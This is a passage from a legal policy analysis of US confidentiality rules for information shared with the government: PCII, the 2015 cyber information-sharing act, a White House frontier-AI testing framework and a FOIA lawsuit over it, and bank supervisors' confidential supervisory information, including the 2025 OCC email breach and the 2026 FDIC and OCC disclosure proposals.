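
ARI uses CISA's four-part framework for deciding what should be a sector. The parts of the sector must provide common functions to the economy, government or society, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate for the risks, and coordination must bring a real benefit. ARI's evidence on disruption is uneven. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but frequent use doesn't show that they depend on them. ARI also notes that banks have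 relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, though much of that software has little to do with the companies that train frontier models. The military's use of AI for targeting in Iran is better evidence of dependence. So is ARI's point that a flaw in one model can spread widely because only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors' software relies on.

Designating AI as an official critical-infrastructure sector would help developers claim PCII protection mainly by making it hard for a DHS reviewer to deny that their systems are vital. It would not make research figures relevant to security or turn CAISI into part of DHS. The proposed baselines could even reduce the protection, because information must be submitted voluntarily to qualify as PCII. If Congress let DHS demand proof that a developer met a baseline, and DHS used that power, the proof would no longer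 qualify.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015", so that companies could warn one another and the government about attacks without worrying about lawsuits. It is separate from the agency with the same initials. The law covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program or a method of getting past a security control. A "defensive measure" is a technique or device that detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

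The U.S. Code bars lawsuits against a private company for sharing or receiving either kind of information if it follows the act's procedures. For most electronic sharing with the government, the company must use a system run by DHS. The rule on public records is stricter than Exemption 4. The bill text held by Cyber Policy Portal requires agencies to withhold the information "without discretion" and cites Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, as newer secrecy statutes must. The act also limits how the government may use the information.

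| | PCII | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Security of critical infrastructure | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures |
| Federal recipient | DHS, or an official it designates | Any agency, but the bar on lawsuits usually requires DHS's system |
| Release under FOIA | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use by regulators | Only with the submitter's consent | Not against a company's lawful activities, but it can inform rules on information systems |
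| Expiry | None | December 11, 2026 |

The act would cover only a little of the example package. If the capability report described an unpatched flaw that the model had found in a widely used program, that description would be a cyber threat indicator, and the developer could give it to CAISI. It is less clear that a prompt that gets past the model's own safeguards would qualify, because the act deals with controls that protect a computer system and its data from intruders, whereas a model's safeguards mostly stop its user from harming someone else. Parts of the diagrams that show how the developer detects intruders might count as defensive measures, but a map of where the weights are stored probably would not. The research figures and anything about pathogens fall outside the act.

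The law has also become unreliable. It originally ran until September 30, 2025, then lapsed for about six weeks. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, one of which was to end on September 30, 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the next funding bill moved that date to December 11. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

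Business groups want the annual defense policy bill to include a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the renewal is held up in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

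If the act lapsed, it would still protect what companies have already shared, because the sunset clause keeps it in force for information that the government obtained beforehand. A lapse would affect new sharing, including through GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July 2026 with help from the AI industry. At the launch, a senior official acknowledged that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", as Protect Democracy notes in its complaint.

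### The White House framework

GOLD EAGLE comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026. The order also gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The classified process determines which models are "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Participating developers give the government access to those models up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the order does not create a licensing system.

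On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the White House AI framework was finished but would not describe it. The official reportedly said that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials previewed the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, but that officials were considering including them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish it.

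### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework and related records on August 7 and sued less than four weeks later. The defendants are the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and two White House offices, one for cybersecurity under the national cyber director and one for science and technology policy. CAISI is not a defendant. The group argued that it needed the records quickly because new models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide whether to extend the 2015 Act. It said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

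In September the group narrowed its request to four things: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement that month. When the government nevertheless withheld everything on October 30, it sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it, and Bot Mutiny has set out the contents:

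| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---:|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government relies on the 2015 Act as its statute for Exemption 3. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed only to the draft order as the legal authority for the two programs.

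Officials wrote the framework's text, and the government does not claim that it is a company's confidential information. The 2015 Act seems a poor fit because it protects threat indicators and defensive measures that someone provides to the government. The government could argue that the whole arrangement is a defensive measure, since early access lets trusted partners repair their systems before attackers get the model, but no company provided the arrangement. If a few sentences repeat a developer's technical warnings, the government could black those out and release the rest.

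The official's remark in August suggests that the framework was not classified then, which would make it harder to withhold under Exemption 1. But officials can classify a document after someone requests it if they follow a stricter procedure. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A judge would probably defer to a detailed explanation of that damage, but might ask why officials had shown the framework to company executives.

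Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts much better than finished rules that officials apply to outsiders. The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to let the government use that privilege to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which officials had circulated well beyond the president's advisers. If agencies now follow the framework when they review models, Protect Democracy can make a similar argument.

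The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft order. The draft predates the signed order and, according to the index, includes a discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Exemption 5 exists largely to protect such exchanges. But withholding the draft still leaves the public without an explanation of the framework's legal basis.

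The 28 messages mix companies' information with the government's decisions. The names come from developers' customer lists, which a rival could use to see who is buying a developer's most advanced model, so the government has a good argument for withholding them under Exemption 4. But the government decided which customers to clear, and any reasons or conditions in the messages are also its own. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. The government says it cannot separate anything across all 46 pages, which is hard to believe unless the messages contain little besides names. The 2015 Act hardly strengthens the case for withholding, because a customer list doesn't describe a cyber threat or a defense against one.

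The earliest of these messages is dated five weeks before the framework's text, so the government was clearing trusted partners before it had finished writing the rules. The text alone might not show how the government chose the first partners.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6. The judge may have little precedent on the 2015 Act. The Department of Justice's July 2026 list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3 includes nothing from title 6 of the U.S. Code, which contains both the 2015 Act and the PCII statute. The list leaves out statutes that no court has considered, so the absence of these two does not mean a court has rejected them. The 2015 Act's wording makes it very likely to qualify under Exemption 3 for genuine threat indicators. The harder question for the judge is whether any of the 29 records withheld under the Act contain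 them.

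## What may banks and their supervisors disclose?

The critical-infrastructure laws mainly protect what companies tell the government. Bank supervisors' rules also protect what the government concludes about a company. Exemption 4 gives such conclusions only weak protection. The bank can't freely disclose them either. It may not advertise praise from examiners, or publish their report to try to show that they were unfair. In the summer of 2026, two of the three main federal supervisors proposed letting banks share such reports more easily, though still in confidence.

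### What examiners see and write

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. Unlike CAISI, these agencies don't need a company's consent to examine it. Their examiners can demand nearly any record, including loan files, board minutes and internal audits, and can question the staff. They then write a report of examination, which rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 and describes its weaknesses. Later they check whether management has fixed them.

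Bank supervisors publish final enforcement orders and part of their evaluation of how well a bank serves its local community, but examination reports and safety ratings stay private.

Most of the private material is confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Federal Reserve's definition, in the eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), covers nonpublic information that the agency creates or obtains in supervising or investigating a bank, and anything derived from it. For example, a passage in a bank's board minutes that summarizes an examiner's criticism is CSI, even though the bank wrote it.

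When a bank gives its supervisor a copy of an ordinary business record, the supervisor's copy is CSI but the bank's own copy is not. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan stored on a bank's computers. The Federal Reserve's rule works the same way, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains. A bank therefore can't make its own records secret by giving them to its supervisor, whereas the broad PCII regulation on civil lawsuits could let submitters do this.

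### Who may see an examination report?

The Federal Reserve claims CSI as its own property, including the copy of the report it sends to the bank. The bank may show the report to its directors, officers and employees, and to those of its affiliates, when it has a business reason. It may also show the report to its outside lawyers and auditors. Other contractors may see what they need for their work if they agree in writing to protect it, and the bank must keep a record of what it gives them. To show the report to almost anyone else, the bank needs written permission from the Federal Reserve's general counsel.

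The people this leaves out often have good reasons for wanting the report. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, an article that predates the current rule, mentioned insurers that cover a bank's directors against lawsuits and potential buyers of the bank. Neither group is on the Federal Reserve's current list.

The agencies have more freedom to disclose than the banks. The Federal Reserve can give CSI to other bank supervisors for a legitimate supervisory purpose, and to the attorney general for enforcing fair-lending laws. Other agencies can apply for it if they explain why they need it and promise to keep it confidential. These rules contain nothing like the ban on using PCII for collateral regulatory purposes. Supervisors examine banks partly so that they can act on what they find, and a bank that shows examiners a violation may be giving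 them the evidence for a penalty.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* makes it a crime for examiners to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for its loans without authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The offense is narrow because it does not mention ratings or criticism of management.

### Exemption 8

FOIA's Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that a financial supervisor prepares or uses. Unlike Exemption 4, it doesn't require that the information come from outside the government, so it covers an examiner's own opinion as well as the bank's loan data.

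The leading case on the breadth of the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for bank examination records is *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978). Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, wanted the OCC's records on whether banks were obeying the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to state the cost of credit clearly. Disclosing violations of that law would probably not have caused a bank run, but the federal appeals court in Washington let the OCC withhold the records because Congress had chosen all-inclusive wording and the judges did not think it was their job to narrow it.

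According to the OCC, courts have since found that the exemption is meant to prevent bank runs, by keeping alarming reports from depositors, and to encourage banks to be open with their supervisors. But a record can qualify without obviously serving either purpose. In 2014 a federal judge in Washington held that the words "related to" cover any document logically connected to one of the listed reports. A report also remains confidential supervisory information (CSI) after the bank it describes has closed.

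The foreseeable-harm requirement that Congress added to FOIA in 2016 also applies to Exemption 8 and has made withholding somewhat harder. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), a journalist requested an independent monitor's report on HSBC's controls against money laundering. A trial judge let the government withhold all of it, but the appeals court sent the case back for closer review of whether releasing at least part of the report would cause foreseeable harm. Exemption 8 is still much stronger than any exemption CAISI can claim for its own findings, but CAISI can't use it because it covers only the supervision of financial institutions.

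### The examination privilege

FOIA exemptions don't help bank supervisors in lawsuits, so they rely on the examination privilege, which judges developed without a statute. The best-known account of it is *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), in which shareholders suing a bank company wanted its supervisors' records. The appeals court in Washington described supervision as a continuing exchange in which examiners comment and the bank responds. Both sides would write less, and more carefully, if they expected their words to be used in court.

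The privilege protects the supervisor's opinions and recommendations, and the bank's responses to them. It does not protect purely factual material. Even for opinions it is only a qualified privilege, so a judge can order disclosure for a good enough reason. The judge weighs five things:

- how relevant the evidence is
- whether the litigant can get the same information elsewhere
- how serious the case is
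- what part the government plays in it
- whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future

The last of these is hard to judge. One order is unlikely to silence many examiners, but examiners would notice if courts granted such orders routinely. A judge who considers only the case at hand will therefore tend to underestimate the harm. But a supervisor can predict this harm in every case without ever having to prove it.

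The privilege belongs to the supervisor. The OCC's position is that only the OCC can waive it, so a bank's consent is not enough to release a report to the bank's opponent.

### Documents from the bank's lawyers

Examiners may also want to read what the bank's lawyers wrote. Outside banking, a company that shows the government a privileged document usually loses the privilege against everyone else. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 decision in which an appeals court joined most other courts in holding that such a disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large". Courts may also treat the company's cooperation as voluntary. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* recounts a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged material to defense auditors. An appeals court held that the disclosure was voluntary because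 MIT had chosen to become a defense contractor.

Congress changed the law in 2006 so that a person who submits information to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). A bank can therefore give the OCC its lawyers' memo on whether its overdraft fees are illegal and still refuse to give the memo to customers who sue over the fees. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that this means banks don't have to choose between satisfying their regulators and keeping the privilege. A companion provision lets federal agencies share privileged material with one another without waiving the privilege.

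The statute preserves the privilege only against outsiders. It doesn't stop the supervisor that received the memo from using it against the bank. It also leaves open whether the bank must hand over the memo. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* tells banks that supervisors can interview in-house lawyers in full and examine all their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. The OCC's own procedural rules support that view in one setting, because they bar the agency from obtaining privileged documents through discovery in its enforcement cases.

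PCII submissions have a similar protection, but no such statute covers a developer that gives CAISI its lawyers' memo on a dangerous capability. The developer would have to persuade a court on other grounds that it had not waived privilege.

### A shareholder asks for the report

Suppose a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve loses a lot of money on loans for office buildings. A shareholder sues, claiming that executives lied to investors when they said the loans were sound. If examiners had criticized those loans a year earlier, their report would be strong evidence of what the executives knew.

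A FOIA request would almost certainly fail because of Exemption 8, and it would not count as a proper request for evidence under the Federal Reserve's rules. The shareholder has to write to the general counsel, describe the material narrowly, and explain why it is relevant and why nothing else would do. The shareholder must also promise to get a protective order, which limits who can see the report and how they can use it. The general counsel can approve the request only if the shareholder shows a "substantial need" that outweighs the need for confidentiality.

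The general counsel is not a neutral judge of this, because the report might embarrass the agency by showing that its examiners missed the problem or that they found it and did too little.

The shareholder could meanwhile demand the report from the bank, but under the rule, both sides must take a civil request back to the general counsel. If the shareholder subpoenas a bank officer instead, the officer must tell the general counsel, appear at the appointed time and "respectfully decline" to answer. The officer may comply with a federal court order if the Federal Reserve has had a chance to oppose it in that court. If a state court orders disclosure, the officer must keep refusing.

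Courts have not always accepted this. In a 1995 dispute between Procter & Gamble and Bankers Trust, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Congress had not empowered the Federal Reserve to tell people to disobey court orders. Other courts have required litigants to finish the agency's procedure before going to a judge. How soon the shareholder gets a hearing therefore depends partly on where he sues.

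When a federal judge does consider the privilege, it may protect some parts of a report and not others. A table of missed payments is factual, so the privilege doesn't cover it. A sentence criticizing management for being slow to recognize losses is an opinion, so the judge would have to weigh the five factors. The shareholder can argue that the sentence is central to his case. The Federal Reserve can answer that he doesn't need it, because the bank's loan files and internal emails are not CSI and he can get them in the ordinary way. That is a good argument if the emails show the executives discussing the losses, but if they don't, the report may be the only proof that anyone warned them.

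The restrictions can also hurt the bank. If the examiners had approved of the loans, the executives would want to show the jury the report, but they too would need permission.

A similar problem can arise before anyone sues, because securities law may require a bank to tell investors about a serious weakness while its supervisor forbids it to say that examiners found one. The bank can describe the weakness in its own words without mentioning the examination, but it may struggle to describe the weakness fully without revealing the examiners' view. The OCC acknowledges this tension and has asked the public how to reduce it.

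### The 2026 proposals

The FDIC published its proposal on June 30 and the OCC on August 5. The FDIC has not significantly revised its disclosure rules in about 30 years, and they require a bank to get approval for almost every disclosure outside its own staff. The FDIC says it routinely approves many of these requests, so the procedure takes time and appears to serve no significant purpose. The OCC goes further and argues that its own rules give secrecy too much weight. It also admits that merging banks need the information so badly that they have an incentive to get around the rules.

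In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that broad designations of confidential supervisory information (CSI) can get in the way of coordination that would make banks safer, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

Both agencies would let banks share CSI with more people without asking first:

| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal | Federal Reserve's current rule |
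|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | With a confidentiality agreement | With an agreement, if US-incorporated | Yes |
| Other service providers | With an agreement | With an agreement and a log, if US-incorporated | With an agreement and a log |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | After a job offer, with an agreement | One at a time for each post, with an agreement and board approval | No |
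| Possible merger partners | Up to three in five years, with an agreement | Up to three per deal, with an agreement | No |
| Nonprofits that combine data from several banks | Asks for comments | With an agreement | No |

Under both proposals, confidentiality agreements would provide much of the protection that prior approval provides now. The recipient must agree in writing to use the information only for the stated purpose, to limit it to people who need it, and not to pass it on. The agreement must also give the supervisor the right to enforce it in court, even though the supervisor is not a party. If a merger partner leaked a report, the FDIC could sue the partner without waiting for the bank to do so. The OCC would also require the recipient to return or destroy the information afterward, and contractors to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself.

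The OCC has given the most thought to mergers. To see a bank's report, a potential merger partner would have to be negotiating in good faith, promise to do its own research, and give up any claim against the OCC over errors in the report. The two banks also could not refer to CSI in their contract. Otherwise a buyer might insist on a right to cancel the deal if the other bank's rating fell, and examiners would know that an honest downgrade could end the merger.

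These safeguards deal with recipients who misuse a report, but not with the pressure on a bank to provide it. A bank can now tell a large technology supplier that the rules forbid sharing its report. If sharing were allowed, the supplier could make the report a condition of doing business, and a bank that refused would look as if it had something to hide. The OCC recognizes the problem and asks whether its controls are enough. Small banks would probably feel this pressure most, although supporters of the proposals expect them to benefit from easier partnerships.

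The provision for nonprofits has a different weakness, which is that banks would choose what to share and with whom. Universities and trade associations could combine anonymized CSI from several banks and publish the results, and trade associations could instead use them to lobby for their members. This research could show whether examiners treat similar banks alike, which outsiders can hardly study now. But a trade association could also collect its members' worst experiences and present them as typical, and nobody outside the agencies would have the other reports needed to check the claim.

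The FDIC would also generally let banks disclose information more than 25 years old, subject to privacy and trade secret laws. The OCC would release records of that age on request unless a FOIA exemption applied and it had good cause to withhold them. The OCC reasons that most of the people involved will have left by then and that the criticisms will no longer describe the bank.

### The FDIC's good-cause test

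For disclosures that still need approval, and for those it makes itself, the FDIC would ask whether there is "good cause". It lists eight factors:

1. whether disclosure serves a legitimate regulatory, supervisory, resolution or law enforcement purpose (resolution means dealing with a failed bank)
2. whether the information is available from another source
3. whether disclosure would burden or harm the FDIC
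4. the scope and nature of the information
5. what the recipient intends to do with it
6. whether disclosure is lawful
7. whether it includes privileged material, trade secrets or confidential commercial information
8. whether disclosure would threaten a bank's soundness or financial stability

The FDIC already uses these factors internally, so publishing them would mostly help applicants understand its decisions. The factors are unweighted and the list is not exhaustive, which leaves officials nearly as much discretion as before. The list also omits the public interest, which a separate list for lawsuits includes. If the FDIC refused a litigant like the shareholder, he could ask it to reconsider within ten business days and then go to court.

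### Why the OCC would stop mentioning criminal penalties

The OCC's current rule warns that anyone who discloses the agency's information without permission may be prosecuted under section 641 of title 18. That law punishes people who steal government property, or who sell or convey without authority any government "record, voucher, money, or thing of value". The OCC wants to remove the warning because it deters lawful disclosures and because two court decisions have cast doubt on such prosecutions.

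The first is *Kelly v. United States* (2020). New Jersey officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor who would not support the governor. The Supreme Court threw out their fraud convictions because the officials had misused the government's power to regulate traffic but had not tried to take its property.

The second, *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), applied this reasoning to information. A consultant learned of coming changes in Medicare payments from a federal health agency employee and told hedge fund traders, who profited from the news. After *Kelly*, the Justice Department changed its position and told the court that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the government itself. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the payment plans were neither property nor a "thing of value"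 under section 641. A bank's rating is similar, because traders might pay a lot for it but the OCC uses it only to supervise the bank.

This is a sound reason to remove a broad warning, but it doesn't make every leak lawful. The *Blaszczak* decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and section 641 lists records separately from things of value, so someone who stole an actual file might still face charges. The OCC says it could refer a case to prosecutors in extraordinary circumstances. Revealing borrowers' names or trade secrets would also remain a separate crime. An agency that wants to punish leaks of its own findings would do better with a statute about those findings than with a general law against theft.

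### Neither proposal is final

The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extended its comment deadline from August 31 to October 5, the same date as the OCC's. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule since, so the old restrictions still apply. The Federal Reserve had made no comparable proposal when Consumer Finance Monitor reviewed the OCC's plan in August.

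If both proposals took effect, the three agencies' rules would be more alike but not identical. Only the OCC would drop its references to criminal prosecution, as Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) points out. The Federal Reserve already lets banks share CSI with contractors, and the FDIC's new rule would mostly match that. But a bank would still need the Federal Reserve's permission to show a Federal Reserve report to a merger partner.

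Many banks hold reports from more than one supervisor, and permission from one agency does not cover another's information. State supervisors also have their own rules. CSBS, the national organization of state bank supervisors, asked the FDIC to make sure banks do not disclose state material by mistake, since some of it looks much like the FDIC's.

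## How well has bank supervisors' secrecy worked?

Bank supervisors can usually keep examination reports from journalists and litigants, but in February 2025 the OCC learned that hackers had had access to its email for about 21 months. The supervisors have since agreed to collect less of banks' most sensitive material. It is harder to establish whether secrecy improves supervision. Its defenders argue that it lets banks and examiners speak frankly and prevents bank runs, while critics think it often protects supervisors from blame. The most useful evidence comes from the records of a failed bank, which the Federal Reserve published in 2023, and from a 1989 law that required supervisors to publish their enforcement orders.

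### The OCC email breach

The hackers got in through an administrator account for the OCC's email system. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025) reported in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* that the breach affected about 103 officials, including senior deputy comptrollers, and exposed roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 onward. Their sources were a draft letter to Congress and people familiar with the breach.

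Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed unusual activity and told the OCC on February 11, 2025. The OCC shut the hackers out the next day. In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) mentioned "a limited number of affected email accounts" and said there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On April 8 it told Congress that the breach was a major incident and that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. In the OCC's announcement, the acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

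Banks had reason to worry that the breach had exposed more than their financial information. According to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, banks regularly give the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own computer systems and the content of National Security Letters, which can identify the targets of secret counterterrorism and espionage investigations. By mid-April the OCC had not told banks whether the hackers had obtained any of this, and some banks had learned the extent of the breach from the press.

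JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America did too, according to press reports that Banking Dive relayed. Citigroup kept sharing information as before. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had not usually emailed classified information anyway. Citigroup was also under an OCC enforcement order at the time, which would have made a refusal awkward.

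David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, sympathized with the banks but told Bloomberg that their response signaled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That seems too strong, because examiners working inside the banks could still see the records they needed. The banks objected to one way of sending information, not to being examined. Still, they responded this way to an agency with far more power over them than CAISI has over developers.

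In June 2025 SIFMA and three other trade groups wrote to the Treasury secretary about the breach (SIFMA, 2025). They complained that some examiners had kept asking banks to send sensitive data through the usual channels while OCC headquarters was still investigating. They also cited an inspector general's report on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had its own breach in 2023. The bureau lacked controls to limit which employees could open confidential supervisory information (CSI) and had no defined process for telling banks about a breach.

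The groups reported that banks received an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. These figures need some caution, because banks would want lighter examinations even if their supervisors' systems were secure. But duplicate requests do create extra copies of banks' information that could be stolen.

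Employees can also take files. *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* (Gannon, Steele and Tahyar) describes the case of an FDIC employee who stole copies of large banks' resolution plans. In 2019 a trial judge concluded that the FDIC had lost only the thumb drives that held the plans. Prosecutors moved to dismiss the case after the Supreme Court's decision in *Kelly* weakened the theory that such information is government property.

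### Leaving the documents at the bank

On July 16, 2026, the three main supervisors announced a common way of handling what they call highly sensitive information. Their examples are network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (in which a bank pays people to try to break into its systems), technical details of specific weaknesses, and succession plans. The security diagrams in the example package would fit this list very well. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) describes roughly this procedure:

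1. At the start of an examination, the examiners tell the bank that it may identify material it considers highly sensitive.
2. The examiners discuss the material with the bank's management and settle whether it belongs in this category and how to protect it.
3. They may then read it at the bank or directly on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarized version.
4. If they decide that they need the information for the supervisory record, they can still take it with their superiors' approval.
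5. A bank that disagrees with the examiners can raise the matter with its main federal supervisor.

The procedure applies to small community banks as well as large ones. The Federal Reserve stressed in its press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), that the agencies would have access to the information at all times during an examination. So the change affects where the documents are, and supervisors can still read them as freely as before.

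This procedure would have limited the damage in 2025, because hackers can't find a network diagram in an OCC mailbox if it never left the bank. It does less to protect what examiners write themselves. If an examiner reads a penetration test at the bank and then emails a colleague about the worst findings, the part most useful to an attacker is now on the agency's servers.

### 72 hours and 36 hours

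The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours about a material compromise of CSI. The trade groups had asked for that deadline in their 2025 letter because existing law only required notice "as expeditiously as practicable and without unreasonable delay". The American Bankers Association called the new commitments "meaningful progress", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

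But the statement expressly gives banks no enforceable rights. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts the promise, made in "a memo nobody can enforce", with the 36-hour deadline the same agencies impose on banks by regulation.

| | Banks' duty to supervisors | Supervisors' promise to banks |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An incident that materially disrupts banking, or is reasonably likely to | A potential or confirmed material compromise of CSI |
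| Deadline | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the bank identifies the incident | When the agency has reason to believe a compromise occurred and has determined which banks it affects |
| Legal force | Binding regulation | None |

Banks have had to comply with the 36-hour reporting rule since May 2022 (Troutman, *Think Fast*, 2021). The comparison with the OCC is slightly too favorable to banks, because the rule covers incidents that disrupt or degrade a bank's operations or services (National Mortgage News, *7 data breach reporting rules banks need to understand*). An intruder who only reads a bank's email might not disrupt anything, so a bank that suffered the same breach as the OCC might not have had to report it under this rule.

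When the 72 hours start matters more than how many hours are allowed. The Federal Reserve's press release counts them from "discovery", but under the statement itself they start only once the agency has also worked out which banks are affected. The OCC confirmed its breach on February 12, 2025. On April 14, the OCC (2025) wrote to bank chief executives that it was still reviewing the emails and would inform each bank if it found that the hackers had seen that bank's information. Under the statement's wording, the agency could have told some affected banks nothing for two months and still kept its promise.

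### What the banks proposed

Nine trade associations published recommendations the same month, in SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). They want supervisors to accept bank-controlled access for most sensitive material, including plans for new products and banks' records on their AI models. The bank would share a screen, let examiners read documents on site, or put the documents in an application that records who looks at what and restricts copying. If a supervisor received its own copy, the two sides would agree in writing on where to store it, who may see it and when to destroy it. Banks would describe merger plans aloud, or disclose them in summary to a few officials, until the plans became public.

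Much of this is sensible. But the associations would go much further than the joint statement and withhold some things entirely, including succession plans, penetration test results, detailed network diagrams and the locations of data centers. An appendix narrows this for the technical material, which banks would withhold only when it would pose "significant operational risks if exploited". Almost any useful penetration test would meet that condition. An examiner who can't see the test has to rely on the bank's account of what the testers found and whether anyone has fixed it.

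Bank-controlled access has disadvantages too. A log of what examiners read would show a bank which loans or employees interested them, which could be a problem if the examiners suspected misconduct. And if supervisors keep few copies, it is harder to check later whether they did their job. The Federal Reserve could review its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in under seven weeks partly because it had the supervisory letters on file.

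### Candor and bank runs

The argument behind the examination privilege is that bankers and examiners would be less candid if they expected outsiders to read their words. Supervisors can demand nearly any record that exists, but they still depend on people to write things down. An executive who is worried about a group of loans can tell an examiner early or wait for the examiner to find the problem, and waiting looks safer if a shareholder's lawyer might later read a record of the conversation.

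Another argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent runs. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can't repay all its depositors at once. If a supervisor published a bad rating, depositors with more than the insured amount would have a reason to withdraw before others did, and the bank might fail because of the announcement. Examiners who foresaw this might also hesitate to give a bank the rating it deserved.

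Peter Conti-Brown, who has written a history of bank supervision with Sean Vanatta, thinks the rules on CSI almost entirely neglect public accountability. In *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, published by Brookings, he argues that customers don't hear about abusive practices examiners have found, and that investors lack information that would affect a bank's share price. Regulators' lawyers also refused to let him and other scholars see some records more than a century old, and agencies deliberately destroyed others.

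His complaint about old records is very hard to rebut, because releasing an examination from 1920 would not start a bank run or embarrass its author. His claim about customers is weaker, because he gives no figures for how many abuses examiners found and did not disclose.

Conti-Brown suggests abolishing CSI, publishing parts of it such as redacted reports or final ratings, or preserving everything and releasing it after a delay. The Federal Reserve already releases its deliberations on interest rates after five years. Publishing a current rating would create the risk of a run most directly, while a delay of several years would avoid most of that risk. The OCC and FDIC's 2026 proposals on information more than 25 years old are a partial step toward delayed release. Conti-Brown prefers a delay of years but wrote that he would accept decades.

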